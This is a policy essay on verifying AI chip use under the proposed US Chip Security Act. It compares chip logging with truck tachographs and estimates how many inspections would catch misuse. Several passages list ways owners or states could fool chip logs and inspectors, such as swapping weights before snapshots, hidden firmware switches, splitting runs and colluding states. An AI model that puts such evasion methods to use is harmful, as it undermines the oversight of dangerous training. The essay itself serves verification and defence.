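American lawmakers are much closer to requiring a check on where chips are than a log of what the chips compute. A location check could show that a chip sold to a Malaysian company is now in China, but not what it is being used for. A chip that never leaves its approved building could still be used to train a forbidden model, perhaps by a customer who rents it from another country.

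The main bill is the Chip Security Act, which eight members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). A version from that July, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists several acceptable methods:

- periodic visits to the approved site to audit or count the chips
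- periodic certification by an American company that all the chips are accounted for and under its secure control
- a signal that the chip exchanges with a trusted server, which shows roughly where it is
- other methods that the Secretary of Commerce may choose.

None of these measures records how chips are used. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, says the draft bill put off telemetry (automatic reports from the chip) and performance limits until after a feasibility study.

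Company certification resembles the self-certification of ELDs, except that the company vouches for where its chips are instead of how they are designed. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post on the March 2026 version, Rehman (2026) points out that "periodic" site visits need not be random or unannounced, so an owner could move evidence before the auditors arrive. Carriers can likewise keep their trucks parked during the pre-announced Roadcheck campaign.

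The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, which gave the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the measure to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that this was the last approval needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure will probably become law, but it had not done so by 4 December. Under the March version, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

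Nvidia is introducing chip tracking before the law requires it. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the company will require "neoclouds", newer firms that rent out AI chips, to run its free tracking software if they are outside the United States. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software covers more than 100,000 chips and uses server data and signal delays.

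Signal delays are evidence of a chip's location because nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a server gets a valid reply one millisecond after sending a signal, the chip can be at most 150 km away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the reply arrive sooner. There is therefore no simple equivalent of the rebroadcast satellite signals that can fool a tachograph, although someone who extracted the chip's secret key could use it to reply from another place.

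CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai, but not from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city just across the strait.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says prototypes already run on the H100.

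The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises the more serious objection that location features would give attackers a new way into the chips. Trucks offer some support for this, since an insecure ELD can give an attacker access to the truck's own systems, which a paper logbook can't.

Foster plans a stricter bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. A licence would control who can use the chip, but inspectors would still need a usage log to find out what the licensee did with it.

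### Truck frauds that would work on chips

The comparison with truck recorders does not come from writers on chip governance, who usually take their precedents from other fields. Ansari draws on nuclear and chemical weapons inspections and on banks' identity checks. CNAS (2024), in a later primer, points to iPhones that block unauthorised apps, Google's remote checks on its own data centres and anti-cheating devices in video games. However, many of the attacks that Shavit and Ansari describe resemble attacks on tachographs.

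| In trucks | With AI chips |
|---|---|
| A driver puts a magnet on the sensor, and the tachograph signs a false record | An owner swaps in innocent weights just before a snapshot it can predict |
| A driver records half the day on a card and half on a paper chart | A developer does part of the training on older chips that keep no log |
| A carrier invents a co-driver to share the hours | A developer splits a run between cloud companies so that each part stays below the reporting threshold |
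| A vendor's support desk deletes driving time | A chipmaker and an owner agree on firmware with a hidden way to turn off the log |
| A vendor uploads a clean log during the inspection | An owner installs the logging firmware shortly before the inspectors arrive |

Engineers designing a chip log could therefore start from the list of truck frauds and ask how each would work in a data centre. Shavit's random snapshots address swapped weights. He suggests countering late installation by having chips prove remotely, well before any inspection, which firmware they are running.

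A counter inside a chip has a clear advantage over a motion sensor because it is on the same piece of silicon as the circuits it measures, so nobody can unscrew it and attach it to a box that imitates a gearbox. An owner can still disguise the work, in which case the counter would sign an accurate number of operations but inspectors would be misled about what the operations were for.

The incentives are also similar. In both cases, the device's owner gains most from a false record, and the manufacturer sells to that owner. Honest AI developers could benefit from a reliable log in the same way as honest hauliers. Shavit describes rival developers who would all prefer to test their models more carefully but cut corners because they can't check on each other.

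European type approval has never fully solved the problem of software updates, and AI chips would face it too. Shavit's scheme depends on the chipmaker signing only firmware that keeps the log, and on the chip blocking any return to an older version that doesn't. Requiring an outside laboratory to approve each update would help catch hidden functions but delay security fixes, as it does with tachographs.

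Old chips would probably remain a problem for years. By 2023, companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of them without the security features that Shavit's log requires. An owner with enough of these could train a fairly large model unobserved, so inspectors could rule out only training runs too large for the old chips. The problem should fade faster than it did in Europe, where the change from paper charts took 14 years. Old chips do a shrinking share of the world's computing as new ones get faster, whereas an old truck carries as much as a new one.

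A registry of chips' owners and locations would help in the meantime. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates one as highly feasible within a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that chips will become harder to track if makers sell them to many small owners, and suggests steering small users towards renting instead. Small American carriers had more hours violations than large ones, which supports that suggestion.

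Inspectors would also need evidence that the owner doesn't control. Roadside officers use tolls and fuel receipts, and the closest equivalents for a data centre are records of electricity use and network traffic. A site drawing one megawatt can run about 1,000 H100s, so if a site draws three megawatts and its owner hands over logs for 1,000 chips, inspectors should ask what is using the other two megawatts. The electricity company has no more reason to lie than a toll operator, although an owner with private generators could avoid this check.

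Power use reveals little about the kind of work chips are doing, just as a fuel receipt shows where a truck was but not who drove it. Ansari found no published error rate for detecting training from power use. Network traffic can reveal that chips are working on the same model, but developers have found ways to train with much less of it. The machines that trained the model INTELLECT-1 synchronised only once every 38 minutes, which makes the traffic pattern easier to hide.

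### How many chips would inspectors have to check?

Shavit's formula for the number of inspections reduces, over a year, to

inspections = ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *q*)

where *p* is the chance of detection the inspectors want and *q* is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds incriminating evidence.

Suppose a company with 1,000 H100s secretly uses 82 of them for a year, roughly enough to train PaLM, a large language model from 2022. If each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of those 82 chips will log at least one in a given month. So *q* is 0.082 × 0.95, or about 0.078, and 29 inspections a year give a 90% chance of catching the company. If the company had 100,000 chips and hid the same run among them, inspectors would need about 3,000 inspections a year for the same chance.

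The formula assumes that inspectors always recognise misuse when they examine a misused chip. Roadside officers often miss misuse in the vehicles they inspect, and a lower success rate can make detection much less likely. Suppose an owner misuses 500 chips, each with an independent 1% chance of inspection. If every inspection of a misused chip reveals the misuse, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. If only one inspection in ten does, the chance of detecting misuse through any given chip falls to 0.1%, and the overall chance falls to 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%.

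Even 39% is too high, because the calculation assumes that inspections succeed or fail independently. An owner would more likely put the same altered firmware on all 500 chips, so inspectors would detect it on the first misused chip they examine if they knew how, and otherwise miss it on every chip. If there is a one-in-ten chance that they know the method, the chance of detection is 0.1 × 99%, or about 10%.

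| | 1% of chips inspected | 2% of chips inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Every inspection of a misused chip succeeds | 99% | Almost 100% |
| One in ten succeeds, independently | 39% | 63% |
| The owner tampers with all the chips in the same way, and there is a one-in-ten chance that inspectors know how to find it | 10% | 10% |

In the last case, doubling the number of inspections achieves nothing. Dutch inspectors had this problem with tachographs whenever carriers switched to a new method of tampering. An agency in that position would do better to take a few chips apart in a laboratory than to repeat a quick test on thousands.

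The way inspectors sample can also make the independence assumption false. If they visit 1% of data centres instead of choosing 1% of chips, and all 500 misused chips are in one building, the chance of detection is 1%.

### Where trucks are a poor guide

The ELD register holds hundreds of products, and a vendor that FMCSA has removed can return under a new name. By contrast, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel made advanced chips as of 2023, and TSMC dominated. A government could reach nearly every new chip by agreeing on a logging design with a handful of firms, and a banned chipmaker could not quickly return under a new name.

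The same concentration makes mistakes harder to correct. FMCSA could remove 133 ELDs in one day because carriers could buy others. If the log in a leading AI chip turned out to be unreliable, no regulator could realistically give owners 60 days to replace every chip. A backdoor added at the factory would affect a whole production run.

Driving is also easier to detect than AI training, because a moving truck always has someone driving it, while a busy chip may be training a model, answering customers' questions or simulating the climate. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but the users were not trying to hide it. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 jobs are training, and that the software classifies 95% of the training jobs and 95% of the other jobs correctly. It will flag about 48 training jobs and about 48 others, so half its flags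 will be wrong even when nobody tries to hide training.

A limit on computing operations would also be less stable than a limit on driving hours, because developers need less computing each year to reach a given level of capability, while drivers need about as much sleep as ever. A regulator would have to keep lowering the limit to cover the same models. Developers can also avoid the limit altogether, for example by training a large model, never releasing it, and using it to teach a smaller one that stays below the threshold.

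Secrecy matters far more for AI chips than for trucks. A truck's log shows where it went and when its driver rested, and an inspector can read it directly. The weights of a leading model are among its developer's most valuable secrets, so inspectors need to verify a chip log without being allowed to see what it describes. Hashes and sealed processors are attempts to make this possible, but Ansari considers perfect privacy and perfect verification to be fundamentally in tension.

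American courts might also be less willing to allow warrantless inspections of AI chip logs. The Seventh Circuit allowed them for ELD logs partly because trucking had a long history of federal regulation, and partly because the logs recorded so little. A government that required detailed logs from AI developers could make neither argument.

Undetected violations also have different consequences. Driving-hours rules can do some good even if inspectors miss most offences, since each illegal trip adds a small risk and a carrier that cheats every week may eventually get caught. But a treaty on AI might exist to prevent a single dangerous model. Once someone has trained it, they can copy the weights without leaving a trace, and a fine won't undo that. As a partial answer, Shavit proposes setting the detection threshold at a fraction of the real limit and inspecting continuously, so that inspectors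 have a chance to find a training run before it finishes.

In other respects, AI chips are easier to monitor than trucks. A large data centre stays in one place, draws a great deal of power and gives off heat that infrared cameras can detect. A big training run occupies many chips for weeks, so inspectors have far more chances to inspect it than they would an 11-hour drive.

The biggest difference between the two cases is that a government might itself cheat on a treaty on AI. In Europe, states approve the tachographs, issue the cards and guard the keys, and the system works only if they do so honestly. Under a treaty on AI, a state could order several companies to contribute a few chips each to a secret run, or give its engineers a laboratory to open chips and read their keys. Ansari thinks that altering thousands of chips one by one would be impractical even for a state, and worries more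 about a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture. He therefore recommends using tamper-evident chips, which owners could not attack without leaving traces for later inspectors, rather than searching for chips that nobody can break.

States also control inspectors' access to chips. An officer can hold a foreign truck at the roadside, but a chip made and used in China never has to cross a border, and China is investing heavily in making its own chips. Inspectors of AI chips would need a country's consent to work there, as nuclear inspectors do.

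To deal with collusion between companies, Shavit proposes sampling all the world's chips as if they had a single owner. For ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimates that detecting a run of about 10²⁵ operations with 90% probability would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate assumes that every country has declared its chips and that inspectors can recognise tampering.
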